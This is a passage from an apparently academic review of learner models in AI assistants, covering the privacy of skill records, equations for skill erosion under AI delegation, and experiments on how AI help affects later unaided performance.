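Memory lets an AI assistant carry information about a user from one chat to another. It is not a learner model, though it can look like one. Cui and colleagues note that such assistants keep a rich record of who the user is and what she has done, but serve productivity and access to information and do not track mastery. For example, a note that the programmer often works with time zones would help an assistant interpret her next question, but it would not show how skilled she is.

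A teaching mode changes how the assistant replies. Khanmigo is instructed to ask questions and not to reveal answers directly, which it could do without estimating the student's skill. Some instructions require a rough estimate. In one version of Lee and colleagues' experiment, the assistant had to classify the user as novice, intermediate or advanced from her latest message and adjust its explanation. Such a label does not track separate skills or how much help the user had with the message. A stored record of unaided skill would need to include at least the skill, the estimate and its uncertainty, the date, and the help the user had.

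*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems with persistent memory, similarly calls for tutors to record the basis for believing that a student has mastered a skill, and to update the estimate as she learns and forgets. The survey found no education benchmark that tests whether a system can detect and reverse a mistaken judgement of mastery.

### Who may see the record, and who may correct it

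The same survey ranks the learner record second only to the medical chart in sensitivity and describes it as the least governed of the long-term records it examined. It found no rules in this area on who may read, amend or erase what a tutor has stored that are comparable to those in FERPA, the US law on the privacy of school records.

At work, the obvious risk is that an estimate meant for choosing hints ends up in a performance review. Employers often pay for the assistant and may control its logs, so they may be able to estimate workers' skill even without a built-in learner model. Ikram and colleagues scored the habits of professional developers from 2,774 stored coding sessions, and a company could do much the same with its own logs. Schools could likewise use a tutor's private estimates to place pupils in classes.

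The estimates are far too weak for such uses. When one right and one wrong reply are picked at random, a tracer with an AUC of 0.65 gives the wrong one a higher forecast about a third of the time. An error that leads an assistant to offer the programmer an unnecessary hint wastes a few seconds of her time, but one that leads her manager to rank her below a colleague does more harm, and she may never learn the reason.

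Consent is harder to obtain at work than in research. LOOM's participants agreed to a two-day study, and the German pupils and their guardians gave written consent. An employee whose company installs an assistant may have no practical way to refuse it, and letting it remember her preferences doesn't mean she has agreed to let it estimate her skill. Meaningful consent would cover the skill record separately, name everyone who can read it, and leave her able to use the assistant without it. There is also a practical reason for these conditions. People who suspect that a manager can see their estimates will probably ask their basic questions elsewhere, and the remaining chats will make them look more skilled than they are.

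A user who can inspect her record can also correct it. LOOM's users could mark a module as already known or irrelevant, and some asked for more control over how their lessons developed. Nobody checked whether users knew the modules they marked as known, and indirect evidence suggests treating such reports with caution. Soderstrom and Bjork's review found that people mistake good performance during practice for learning. In Abdelghani and colleagues' study, pupils said beforehand what kind of help they wanted, and their requests matched these intentions 32.9% of the time, compared with 32.4% expected by chance. These pupils were predicting their behaviour rather than their skill, but the result still gives little reason to treat self-reports as exact.

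If the programmer tells the assistant that a colleague was using her account last Tuesday, or that she had already found the bug and wanted only a second opinion, the assistant should accept the correction and recompute its estimate, because she is the better source for such facts. It should treat her claim to have a skill as one more piece of evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the estimate is 0.40, and that 90% of people with the skill and 50% of people without it would say they have it. Her claim should then raise the estimate to about 0.55. If she and the assistant still disagree and the answer matters to her, an unaided check could settle it, provided that it is worth her time.

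## Modelling skill that fades when the AI does the work

One change lets Bayesian knowledge tracing represent erosion under AI use: separate learn and forget rates for tasks the user does herself and tasks she delegates to the AI. A delegated task gives no answer to apply Bayes' rule to, so only the second step of the update remains:

New L = L(1 − F) + (1 − L)T

F and T are now the forget and learn rates for delegated tasks. If she always works the same way, her average chance of having the skill settles where gains and losses balance, at T / (T + F).

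Suppose, using invented numbers, that the programmer's learn and forget rates are 0.10 and 0.02 when she fixes time-zone bugs herself, and 0.01 and 0.05 when her assistant fixes them. Her long-run chance of having the skill is 0.83 if she fixes every bug herself and 0.17 if she delegates them all. About 11 delegated bugs would lower that chance from 0.83 to 0.50.

Unlike the standard model, this one lowers its estimate of the programmer's skill over her year of delegation. With the new rates and the same guess and slip, the estimate is about 0.98 after ten unaided fixes and drops to 0.20 over a year in which she delegates 50 bugs and attempts none herself. One unaided fix would then raise it to 0.57. But the drop comes entirely from the rates the developer chose. If those are wrong, the assistant will confidently report a loss that never happened.

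The two pairs of rates also help separate the lasting effects of AI assistance. A lower learn rate under delegation represents missed practice, while a good explanation would raise that rate by teaching her something. Skill can erode even if the forget rate stays the same. If delegation cuts the learn rate to 0.01 but leaves the forget rate at 0.02, her long-run chance of having the skill still falls from 0.83 to 0.33, because practice no longer makes up for ordinary forgetting. A falling score on unaided checks therefore doesn't show that using AI is worse for a skill than not using the skill.

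Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026), in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, use a finer version with a series of skill levels. A person moves up or down one level at a time, depending on how much effort she makes. Better AI assistance raises output at every level, but people respond by making less effort, and their skill falls. The paper proves that this loss of skill can outweigh the direct gain, in which case more assistance lowers long-run productivity.

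### The augmentation trap

Other models treat skill as a quantity that drifts continuously. Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, use this law:

dS/dt = κ[S̄(1 − u) − S]

S is the worker's current skill and S̄ is her potential, the level she would reach by always working without AI. The intensity of AI use, u, runs from 0 to 1, and κ sets how fast skill changes. If u stays constant, skill settles at S̄(1 − u), so a worker who uses AI at half intensity ends up at half her potential skill.

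If S̄ is 1, this is the mastery model in continuous time, with a learn rate of κ(1 − u) and a forget rate of κu. The same κ therefore scales both learning and forgetting. Caosun and Aral set κ to 0.3 per year in most of their examples, so a worker who stops using AI recovers half of her lost skill in about 2.3 years.

The worker's output is

(1 − u)S + u(α + βS − γu)

The first term is her own contribution. In the second, α is the part of the AI's benefit that doesn't depend on her skill, β is the part that does, and γ makes each extra bit of AI use worth less than the last. Using more AI raises output immediately but lowers her skill over years, so how much to use depends on how far ahead the person deciding looks.

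Caosun and Aral compare a worker planning a ten-year career with a manager who expects to stay three years, setting α to 0.8 and β to 1.3. The first two rows below are their results. The other rows follow from their equations with γ set to 1, a value that reproduces their results to within rounding.

| | No AI | Worker chooses | Manager chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run AI use | 0 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
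| Long-run skill | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Output just after adoption | 1.00 | 1.15 | 1.24 |
| Long-run output | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Total output, discounted at the worker's rate | 10.00 | 10.25 | 10.07 |

Even the worker, who foresees her loss of skill exactly, chooses a path that ends slightly below where she started, because the early gains are worth more to her. Caosun and Aral call this steady-state loss. They reserve "augmentation trap" for cases where the worker's lifetime welfare is lower than it would have been without AI. In this example, the manager's policy narrowly avoids the trap, with lifetime welfare of 10.07 compared with 10 without AI. But if the worker also valued her skill for other reasons, such as being able to change jobs, at just 4% of what it produces in unaided work, the manager's policy would leave her worse off than no AI.

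In this model, a worker who chooses for herself whether to use AI never falls into the trap, because she can always decline. This assumes she knows the skill law and plans with it. A worker who doesn't notice her skill slipping could still fall into the trap, though an assistant with a learner model might be able to warn her.

The long-run outcome can also depend on where a worker starts. When AI mostly replaces skill (β below 1) and is productive enough, the best policy for weaker workers is to use it for everything, and their skill falls to zero. Stronger workers hardly use it and reach their full potential. In one example, where potential is 5, the dividing line is a starting skill of about 1.67. *The Capability Transfer* (Catrinescu, 2026) extends the model to a firm with junior and senior staff, working from the April version, which Caosun and Aral have since revised. Juniors can become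 seniors only by working on tasks the AI doesn't cover, and those tasks become fewer as the AI improves.

### When reliance responds to skill

The workers and managers in that model plan ahead. Huang and Vishnoi assume something simpler, that people delegate more when the AI has been doing better than they have. Their model has two quantities, the user's skill θ and the share of tasks she delegates p, and each affects the other:

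dθ/dt = θ(1 − θ)[(1 − p)(1 − θ) − Δpθ]

dp/dt = k p(1 − p)[(1 − θ)² − (1 − θₐ)²]

In the first equation, the term (1 − p)(1 − θ) is learning from the tasks she does herself, which slows as she has less left to learn. The term Δpθ is the loss from delegated tasks, and Δ sets the strength of that loss. The factor θ(1 − θ) keeps skill between 0 and 1 by slowing all change near those limits.

The second equation compares her expected loss on a task, (1 − θ)², with the AI's, (1 − θₐ)², where θₐ is the AI's skill. p rises at a speed set by k when the AI is better than she is, and falls when she is better.

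If p never changes, only the first equation matters, and skill always settles at the same level wherever it started:

θ = (1 − p) / (1 − p + Δp)

If the user delegates half the tasks and the decay strength is 2, the long-run skill level is 0.5 / 1.5, or one third. If the decay strength is 1, the level is 1 − p, where p is the share of tasks delegated. This is the same long-run level as in Caosun and Aral's law when potential is 1.

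When p responds to performance, there are two stable outcomes, full skill with no delegation and no skill with full delegation, and the starting point determines which one a user reaches. Using values from the paper's illustrations, suppose a user has a skill of 0.4, the AI has a skill of 0.5, the decay strength is 2 and k is 3. If she begins by delegating 30% of her tasks, she improves at first, but the AI is still better, so she delegates more. Her skill peaks at about 0.43, when she is delegating about 40%. After that, she loses more skill from delegation than she gains from practice, and she ends up with none. If she begins at 10%, she learns fast enough to overtake the AI, starts delegating less, and moves toward full skill.

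At the start, the user who delegates 30% has an average loss of 0.327, compared with 0.36 without AI, so her early results would give her no reason to delegate less. In the long run her loss is 0.25, the AI's own level, while without AI it would have fallen to zero.

Better AI makes the low-skill outcome more likely because she has to become more skilled before she stops delegating more, and she practises less in the meantime. The effect can be large. Someone whose skill equals the AI's tips towards low skill if she delegates more than

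(1 − θₐ) / (1 − θₐ + Δθₐ)

When the AI has a skill of 0.5, a user with the same skill has a tipping point of 33%. When the AI has a skill of 0.8, a user who matches it has a tipping point of 11%. Less skilled users never have a higher tipping point than more skilled ones, so with the 0.8 AI, the tipping point for the user at 0.5 falls from 33% to 11% or less. Huang and Vishnoi also find that overestimating the AI's skill has the same effect as a real improvement, because people respond to how good they believe the AI is.

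The pessimism depends partly on comparing AI with people who, in this model, eventually become perfect if they practise without it, and therefore better than any AI with a skill below 1. For tasks at which AI is already better than people will ever be, full delegation would still remove the skill, but it would not lower the quality of the work. There would then have to be another reason to preserve the skill, such as what happens when the AI fails.

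### Practice that depends on the AI failing

Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, start from those failures. A firm chooses an engagement level h between 0 and 1, which is how much of the work it routes through the worker even though the AI would do it better. The AI has a capability α, the quality of its output when it works, and a probability π of failing. For a worker whose skill s is below α, skill in the next period is

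s + (1 − π)[h(φπ + γ) − γ](α − s)

with a lower limit of zero. Here γ is the rate of erosion and φ the rate of learning. Multiplying out the brackets gives a learning term containing π(1 − π), which is largest when the AI fails half the time. The reasoning is that a worker learns both from seeing good output and from having to take over. An AI that never works shows her nothing useful, and one that never fails gives her no practice.

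Skill holds steady when the worker's engagement, h, equals γ / (φπ + γ), where π is the AI's failure rate. With the values from one of the paper's examples (φ = 0.5 and γ = 0.3), the firm must keep engagement at 57% if the AI fails 45% of the time, and at 92% if it fails 5% of the time. But the firm has less reason to pay for that engagement when the AI fails less often, because it needs the worker's skill less often. Researchers on automation have described this paradox since the 1980s.

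The result depends on what people learn from. Singh and colleagues also consider a version in which workers learn only from watching the AI succeed. The engagement needed to hold skill steady is then γ / (φ + γ), or 38% with the same values, however reliable the AI is. Which version better fits the programmer depends on whether she learns more from reading the assistant's correct fixes or from repairing its bad ones. A log of which fixes she had to repair, followed by checks of her skill without the assistant, could help show which.

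### Whether a population can go back

*Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) models a population whose members can switch to AI and back. People lose skill while working with AI, gain it while working without it, and tend to copy whoever is doing better. If nobody uses AI, it spreads only if AI-assisted work is worth more than an expert's unaided work. Once everyone depends on AI, the population returns to unaided work only if someone who gives it up can regain enough skill to be worth copying before she switches back.

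Whether people regain a lost skill depends on how fast they relearn it, not on how fast they lost it. In one set of simulations, recovery was possible only when AI-assisted work was worth less than about 0.32 times as much as expert work. Doubling the speed of relearning raised this threshold to 0.49, while a fourfold difference in how fast the skill eroded did not change it.

In Lambiotte's model, the faster skill erodes, the less time a temporary advantage needs to lock people into depending on AI. Lambiotte doubled the value of AI-assisted work from 0.6 to 1.2 for a limited time, as a period of low prices might, and then restored it. If people reconsider their use of AI about once a week, a 15-week boost had no lasting effect in any run, while a 17-week boost left the population dependent in every run. Lambiotte did not calibrate the model against data, so these thresholds show which quantities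 matter but are not forecasts.

### The equations disagree about who loses most

In these models, practice builds skill and delegation lets it fade. They differ on whether experts or beginners lose skill faster when they delegate, which is an important question for an assistant. The table shows how fast skill falls under full delegation in each equation, relative to the rate for a user whose skill is 0.6. The figures for Singh and colleagues' model use an AI capability of 0.95 and no engagement.

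| Model | Skill 0.3 | Skill 0.6 | Skill 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caosun and Aral | 0.50 | 1 | 1.50 |
| Huang and Vishnoi | 0.44 | 1 | 0.56 |
| Singh and colleagues | 1.86 | 1 | 0.14 |

In Caosun and Aral's law, people lose skill in proportion to how much they have, so experts lose the most. Singh and colleagues make the loss proportional to the AI's lead over the worker, so beginners lose the most and anyone at or above the AI's level loses nothing. In Huang and Vishnoi's equation, skill fades fastest at two thirds of the maximum and very slowly near the top. An assistant built on Caosun and Aral's law would therefore give experts less help, while one built on Singh and colleagues' equation would give beginners less.

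None of the papers presents these patterns as a finding about people. Huang and Vishnoi describe the factor θ(1 − θ) as a geometric choice for keeping skill within bounds, and say the model is meant to characterise qualitative behaviour. Singh and colleagues call their learning term a parsimonious reduced form. These choices are reasonable for a theorem about whether two stable outcomes can exist, and Huang and Vishnoi checked that their theorem still held under several changes to the equations. But an assistant needs a transition model that gives a numerical forecast for one person, and the choice of equation could affect that forecast more than anything in the person's log.

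### Help that teaches

Most of these models also leave out the teaching effect. Caosun and Aral assume that AI use always reduces the net build-up of skill, and say their results don't apply where it builds skill. In Huang and Vishnoi's variant, where the user learns from the AI's output, full delegation leaves her with a skill of βθₐ / (β + Δ) instead of zero, where β is now the strength of that learning. If the learning is half as strong as the decay, she ends up with a third of the AI's skill. This learning makes the low-skill outcome less severe but doesn't eliminate it.

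Even this variant uses single numbers for the delegated share p and the intensity u, so it can treat a hint, an explanation and a finished fix differently only if a developer can convert them to the same scale. Separate rates for each kind of help, similar to those in the Help model, would remove the need for a common scale.

Studies of earlier tools give some reason to doubt that delegation always erodes skill. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites two meta-analyses, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which using calculators improved pupils' operational and problem-solving skills. It also reports that handing a task to a tool tends to reduce unaided memory and skill for that material. Both can be true if pupils lose some fluency in long division but spend the time working out which calculation a problem needs. A model with a single skill can't represent both changes. The programmer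 might likewise forget the syntax for converting time zones while getting better at diagnosing the bugs, and an assistant that tracked only "debugging" would have to record this as either a gain or a loss.

### Estimating the rates

Huang and Vishnoi explain how to fit their model to real records. The share of delegated tasks gives p, unaided checks at random times give θ, and changes in both between periods give the decay and reliance rates. They demonstrate this only on synthetic data. Caosun and Aral propose an experiment in which a firm randomly assigns workers different levels of AI use and tests them without AI at the start and every six months.

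Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, define a simpler measure, which is the change in a person's unaided performance between two checks divided by the time between them. It has the advantage of needing no theory of how skill is lost, but an assistant can't use a single slope to predict what would happen under a different kind of help. They tested the measure in a simulation in which they set the rate of skill loss themselves.

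The slope would also be very noisy for one person. Suppose the programmer's true success rate on unaided bugs falls from 90% to 80%, and each check consists of ten bugs. The standard error of the difference between the two checks is about 16 percentage points, which is larger than the fall itself. She would be unlikely to agree to checks ten times as long, so a developer would have to estimate the rates from many users together and adjust them only slightly for each user.

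### Forgetting and relearning

Research on forgetting provides a partial check on how fast skill fades in these models. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies as implying that unused cognitive skills have half-lives of weeks to months. Caosun and Aral's illustrative rate corresponds to a half-life of 2.3 years. After three months of full delegation, a worker would keep 93% of her skill at that rate, but only 50% with a half-life of three months. Different skills probably fade at very different speeds, so neither figure would be a safe default for an assistant.

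Frigerio and colleagues also add a floor below which skill never falls, which makes a large difference to long-range forecasts. Suppose a user's unaided score drops from 1.0 to 0.8 over three months without practice (invented figures). After two years without practice, her score will be 0.17 if skill decays towards zero, but 0.70 if it decays towards a floor of 0.7. Two checks can't distinguish these cases, so a third a few months later would be more useful than measuring the first two more precisely.

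Skill may also not decay at a constant rate. In the memory experiments that Hermann Ebbinghaus published in 1885, which Huang and Vishnoi cite, forgetting was fast at first and then slowed. If skills fade the same way, a rate fitted to the first month after someone starts delegating will overestimate the loss over the following year. However, Ebbinghaus was memorising lists of syllables, and debugging draws on procedures and judgement that may last longer.

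He measured forgetting by how much less time he needed to relearn a list than to learn it the first time. All the equations above omit that saving because they represent skill as a single number, so an expert who has declined to 0.2 and a beginner who has just reached 0.2 will improve at the same speed. With the invented rates from the start of this section, each would need to work through about five bugs unaided to get from 0.2 to 0.5, though a real former expert might need only one.

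Lambiotte points out that studies of earlier technologies have more often measured reduced learning, or poor performance while using the tool, than the erosion of skills people already had. He recommends measuring both erosion and relearning because they play different roles. An assistant could measure both by letting a programmer work through several bugs in a row after a long period of delegation. If she fails the first of four bugs but fixes the other three, she has lost some readiness but little of what she knew, and a short refresher would be enough before she has to work without the assistant. If she fails all four, she needs teaching.

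## What experiments show about AI help and later unaided performance

To use any of the equations for fading skill, a developer needs to know how much skill people gain or lose when an AI helps them. Researchers have run many trials in which people work with an AI and then without it, with mixed results. High-school pupils who practised mathematics with GPT-4 did worse on a later exam than pupils who had no AI, but undergraduates who studied a new topic with ChatGPT did better on a later test than those who studied without it.

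Fan distinguishes five things that are easy to confuse when reading such results: the help a system is set up to give, the thinking the user actually does, the output (assisted performance), and the user's unaided skill before and after. The kind of help does not determine who does the thinking. A programmer who is given only hints can keep asking until they reveal the fix, and one who is given a finished fix can still work out why it works.

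Experimenters can randomly assign the help people get but can't directly control how people think while using it. Three of the experiments Fan reviewed randomised the kind of help. Most of the others randomised only access to an AI and then recorded how people chose to use it, so their conclusions about good and bad ways of using AI come from comparing people who made different choices.

### Practice with answers available

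Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, randomly varied the help given to about 1,000 high-school mathematics pupils in Turkey. As Fan reports the results, pupils with plain GPT-4 did 48% better on practice problems than pupils without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without AI. Another group used the same model with instructions to give hints instead of solutions. They did 127% better on practice problems than pupils without AI, and their exam scores were not detectably lower.

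Both AI groups used the same model, so the difference between their results probably came from how it helped. But the 127% improvement in practice brought no matching improvement in the exam, so it was nearly all a scaffolding effect. A learner model that treated practice results as a measure of unaided skill would have wrongly ranked both AI groups far above the pupils without AI.

Liu looked for an effect within a single session of about 15 minutes, in three trials that recruited 1,222 adults. In the two fraction trials, participants in the AI group solved 11 or 12 problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar. GPT-5 already had each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone got three more problems. The third trial used the same design with reading comprehension. Participants could skip any problem without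 penalty.

| Trial | People analysed | Solved, after AI | Solved, no AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first trial | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second trial | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first trial probably exaggerates the harm. Liu excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants with AI could pass by copying its answers. This removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the 191 in the AI group. The second trial screened people with an unaided pretest instead, and the gap was 6 points, compared with 17 in the first.

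In all three trials, the difference in skipping is about half as large as the difference in solving, though the difference in skipping is not statistically significant in the second trial. Someone who skips a fraction problem may well be able to solve it, particularly when her pay doesn't depend on the answer. Part of what Liu measured may therefore be a loss of willingness to try rather than a loss of skill. An assistant that scored abandoned attempts as failures would confuse the two. Liu tested people immediately, so the trials don't show whether either effect lasts until the next day.

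In the second trial, the 61% of the AI group who said they mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while the 27% who mainly asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the control group. The remaining 12%, who reported not using the AI at all, solved 89%. They had done much the same work as the control group, so their 12-point lead over it probably reflects differences between the people themselves. The gap between people who asked for hints and people who asked for answers could have the same cause, so these results don't establish that hints are safe. The groups had similar pretest scores, but the pretest consisted of three easy fraction problems and could not have detected much difference in skill.

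The trial closest to the programmer's case is Shen and Tamkin's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). Software engineers learned an unfamiliar programming library, some with access to AI. According to Fan, those with access scored 17% lower on a later quiz (0.74 standard deviations) and were not significantly faster. In screen recordings, lower scores were associated with delegating the work and preserved learning with staying engaged in it, although here too people chose their own approach. Because the library was new to the engineers, the lower scores reflect missed practice rather than lost knowledge.

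### Trials in which AI raised later scores

In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. Half of the lab sessions allowed AI. On a test taken straight afterwards without any resources, students in those sessions answered 63.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 56.3% for the others, a gain of 0.28 standard deviations. On an unannounced test a week later, they were still ahead by 3.9 percentage points, or 0.21 standard deviations (p = 0.068). They also wrote better unaided essays that week.

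The first figure may be a little high, because students with AI access broke the rules more often during the immediate test. Without the rule-breakers, the gain is between 0.15 and 0.27, depending on how rule-breaking is defined. Nobody broke the rules on the test a week later.

Two features of the task may explain why AI helped here but did harm in Liu's trials. Everyone had the same study time, so students who saved effort on writing could put it into reading and searching, and on average they did. The tests also asked mainly for facts and concepts, which people can learn by being told, whereas fractions and programming depend more on rules that Anderson and colleagues believed people acquire only by doing. For the programmer, an explanation of how servers store times might therefore help later unaided work, while a finished bug fix might harm it.

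Contractor and Reyes also report that the gains persisted among students who used AI as a tutor and faded among those who had it write for them. This contrast fits the other studies, but the evidence is weak. Fewer than ten students (9% of the AI users) had AI write for them, and they chose to use it that way.

The same paper finds an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations from AI across 14 other experiments (95% interval 0.08 to 0.29). The harmful results are therefore not typical of all AI help, though many of the 14 experiments tested tutors built for teaching.

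Some larger classroom trials also found gains. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports one with 1,763 pupils in 48 mathematics classes in Sierra Leone. Half of the classes were assigned to spend half their mathematics lessons on Gemini's Guided Learning for eight weeks. Of the tool's messages, 76% included a leading question and 2% gave a direct solution. These classes scored 0.26 standard deviations higher than the others on tests that an outside organisation designed and ran. Pupils who started stronger gained more. If the fitted trend is right, a pupil one standard deviation below average gained only about 0.06 standard deviations. A transition model may therefore need to let the effect of help depend on the user's current skill.

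Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, let instructors build the AI tools they thought would suit their students. Classes started using the tools either immediately or a term later. Across 7,200 students, scores on exams taken without AI rose by 0.26 to 0.32 standard deviations, depending on the analysis.

Li and colleagues contrast this gain with the harm found in other major studies. They credit the gain to the instructors' freedom to design the tools, whereas everyone in the other studies had to use the same tool. They may be right, but they did not randomise who designed the tools, and their trial was too small to show which of the 33 types of AI use worked.

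Access to AI help can also make little difference because people ignore the help. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) found in a school experiment that practice with Khanmigo produced gains similar to those from Khan Academy practice without AI. The median student sent the tutor a message on only a third of practice days, and in 17% of the exercise sessions that included a mistake. Since most students hardly used the tutor's hints, such a result doesn't show that hints have no effect on skill.

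These classroom trials show that AI can improve how well students perform without it. They don't isolate the learn rate for any one kind of help, because each tested a bundle that included lesson plans, teacher training or several tools.

### Estimating a hidden skill before and after AI access

Wu and colleagues went beyond comparing average scores by treating each person's ability as a hidden quantity and estimating how it changed. Their study therefore comes closest to a fitted transition model for AI help.

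In each puzzle, people put six objects in order using five clues. They worked without AI in the first and last phases, which lasted about eight minutes each. In the 20-minute middle phase, one group of 42 still had no AI, while the other 82 people could ask it for the position of one object in exchange for points. The deduction was 0.1 points for 43 of them and 0.18 points for the other 39, and a full solution was worth one point. Of the 82, 33 never asked.

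The observation model uses two signals of ability θ, the number of objects in the right place and the logarithm of the time taken. For the first phase,

accuracy = μ_A + θ₁ + noise

log time = μ_R − θ₁ + noise

The constants μ_A and μ_R are average levels, and the minus sign means that abler people tend to be faster. The change in ability, δ, is the transition model:

δ = α₀ + α_θ θ₁ + α_solo × solo share + noise

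Solo share is the fraction of working time in the middle phase that a person spent on a puzzle before asking for help, or 1 if she never asked. Final ability is θ₃ = θ₁ + δ, and it produces the accuracy and times of the last phase in the same way as before. Wu and colleagues fitted all parts of the model together, so uncertainty about a person's starting ability carries over into the estimate of how much she improved.

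| Term | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Average gain (α₀) | 0.668 | 0.485 to 0.851 |
| Starting ability (α_θ) | −0.531 | −0.756 to −0.307 |
| Solo share (α_solo) | 0.125 | 0.002 to 0.246 |
| Solo share, adjusted for the price of help | 0.114 | −0.017 to 0.245 |
| Number of requests, replacing solo share | 0.0004 | −0.122 to 0.124 |

Suppose someone starts half a unit above average, where one unit is roughly the spread between people. Her predicted gain is about 0.53 (0.668 − 0.266 + 0.125) if her solo share is one standard deviation above the mean, and about 0.28 if it is one standard deviation below.

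However, solo share was not randomised. People who are lost may ask for help at once, so a low solo share may result from slow learning rather than cause it, as with the children's help requests in the Reading Tutor. Adjusting for starting ability removes some of this confounding, but a few puzzles in eight minutes measure ability only roughly. The interval also includes zero once the model accounts for the price of help.

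The price was random, so comparing the three groups gives firmer evidence about cause. In the last phase, all three placed about the same number of objects correctly, but people whose help had been cheap took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for people who had no AI (p = 0.01). Missed practice may have slowed them down. An assistant that recorded only whether the programmer fixed a bug would not detect this kind of loss.

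In predicting the accuracy of people left out of the fitting, the solo-share model had an average squared error of 0.809, compared with 0.831 for the version with request counts and 0.893 for a version that gave everyone the same expected gain. The differences are modest, and the last version did worse partly because it ignored starting ability. Even the best version leaves most of the variation between people unexplained, which is a reason not to forecast one user's skill from how she works with an assistant.

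The model also doesn't have to separate the person's skill from the AI's contribution, the hardest problem an assistant faces, because it uses no scores from the middle phase. It doesn't need them because everyone took an unaided test before and after that phase. When Wu and colleagues did predict final results from middle-phase scores, their predictions were too high for the people who had used AI.

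Judging people by their assisted performance can rank them wrongly as well as overestimate their skill. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), 97 people's scores with AI correlated at −0.307 with their scores without it, so ranking them by assisted scores would tend to favor those who did worse without it. People who thought aloud in at least 40% of their messages did better in the unassisted games than people who had never had AI, but they chose to think aloud, so thinking aloud may not have caused the difference. As a group, people who had used AI showed no reliable advantage in the unassisted rounds, but they rated their success there higher.

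### Evidence about skills people already had

Nearly all these trials studied people who were still learning the task, so they can show that people missed practice but not that they lost skill they already had. Liu's participants already knew some arithmetic, but a drop in performance in the minutes after losing an AI sidebar is weak evidence about whether they had lost any of that knowledge.

A decline over several years can also result from missed practice. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) compares problems that AI can easily solve with problems it can't, on a learning platform before and after ChatGPT's release. Relative to the other problems, students' results on the AI-solvable ones got worse in supervised retention tests and better in unsupervised ones, where the odds of a correct answer rose by 85%. A general decline among students can't explain both changes, but AI use during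 the unsupervised tests can explain the improvement there. These students were learning the material, so although the pattern suggests that they retained less than earlier students had, it doesn't show that any individual lost a skill.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence on experts. It studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres, who had an average of nearly 28 years of experience and had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021, the centres introduced an AI that marks possible polyps on the screen during the examination, which was then switched on or off depending on the date. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, 28.4% of the time in the three months before the AI arrived and 22.4% in the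 three months after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5).

This design repeatedly checks the same experienced doctors without AI, which none of the student trials does. But every centre introduced the AI within a few weeks, so no group of doctors carried on without it. Switching the AI on and off by date could show how much it helps on a given day, but not how working with it changes a doctor over time, because all the doctors had worked with it.

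Anything else that changed between autumn and winter could therefore have caused the drop. The patients' median age fell from 62 to 59, which would lower the detection rate, and the share of men rose from 38% to 45%, which would raise it. After the researchers adjusted for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower. They could not adjust for unrecorded differences between the two groups of patients.

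Even if the AI was responsible, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They may have searched less carefully on days without it because they were used to it pointing things out. The speed of the fall gives this explanation some support. With the AI on in about half of the later examinations, Caosun and Aral's law with their illustrative rate predicts a loss of about 4% of skill in three months, but the detection rate dropped by a fifth. Either this skill fades much faster than they assumed or something besides fading contributed. If the doctors had merely become less attentive, their results should recover soon after the AI is removed, whereas lost skill would take practice to rebuild. Budzyń and colleagues' data end too early to show which of these happened.

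Experts can also gain from AI. Contractor and Reyes cite a 2026 study by Autor and colleagues in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. Perhaps the seniors knew enough to recognise what was worth copying. A transition model in which AI use always erodes an expert's skill would have wrongly predicted a decline for the senior lawyers.

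### What it would take to estimate a transition model

Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, sets out a trial protocol for fact-checking tools that separates what past help leaves behind from what present help adds. It uses two differences:

lasting effect = later unaided score after working with AI − later unaided score after a comparison activity

present effect = score with the tool now − score without it now

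The second is the scaffolding effect, which Trattner calls the "tool-removal cost". It doesn't measure loss of skill, because a tool can add 20 points to someone's work even when they have learned a great deal from using it.

The interpretation of the first difference depends on what the comparison group does. The protocol has two such groups, one that practises checking claims without AI and one that spends the time on something unrelated. In Trattner's hypothetical example, later accuracy is 70% after working with AI, 70% after practising alone and 60% after unrelated activity. The AI users learned as much as they would have from practising alone, and scored 10 points higher than they would have without practice. If we change the AI group's score to 64%, its users still do 4 points better than after unrelated activity, but 6 points worse than after practising alone. A trial with only one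 of these comparisons would show only the benefit or only the harm.

Detecting skill erosion also requires a test at the start that is as hard as the later one. For experienced people, the group with no practice is especially useful because it shows how much they would have forgotten anyway.

The protocol also randomises the form of the help. Some people see the AI's verdict first, while others see the evidence and must record a judgment before seeing the verdict. Researchers have begun to compare forms of help in this way. *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026) compared a plain assistant with three redesigned ones among 85 people. Guided hints produced the largest learning gains and the plain assistant the smallest, although its users felt they understood the material well. Each version had only about 21 users, so the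 ranking is tentative.

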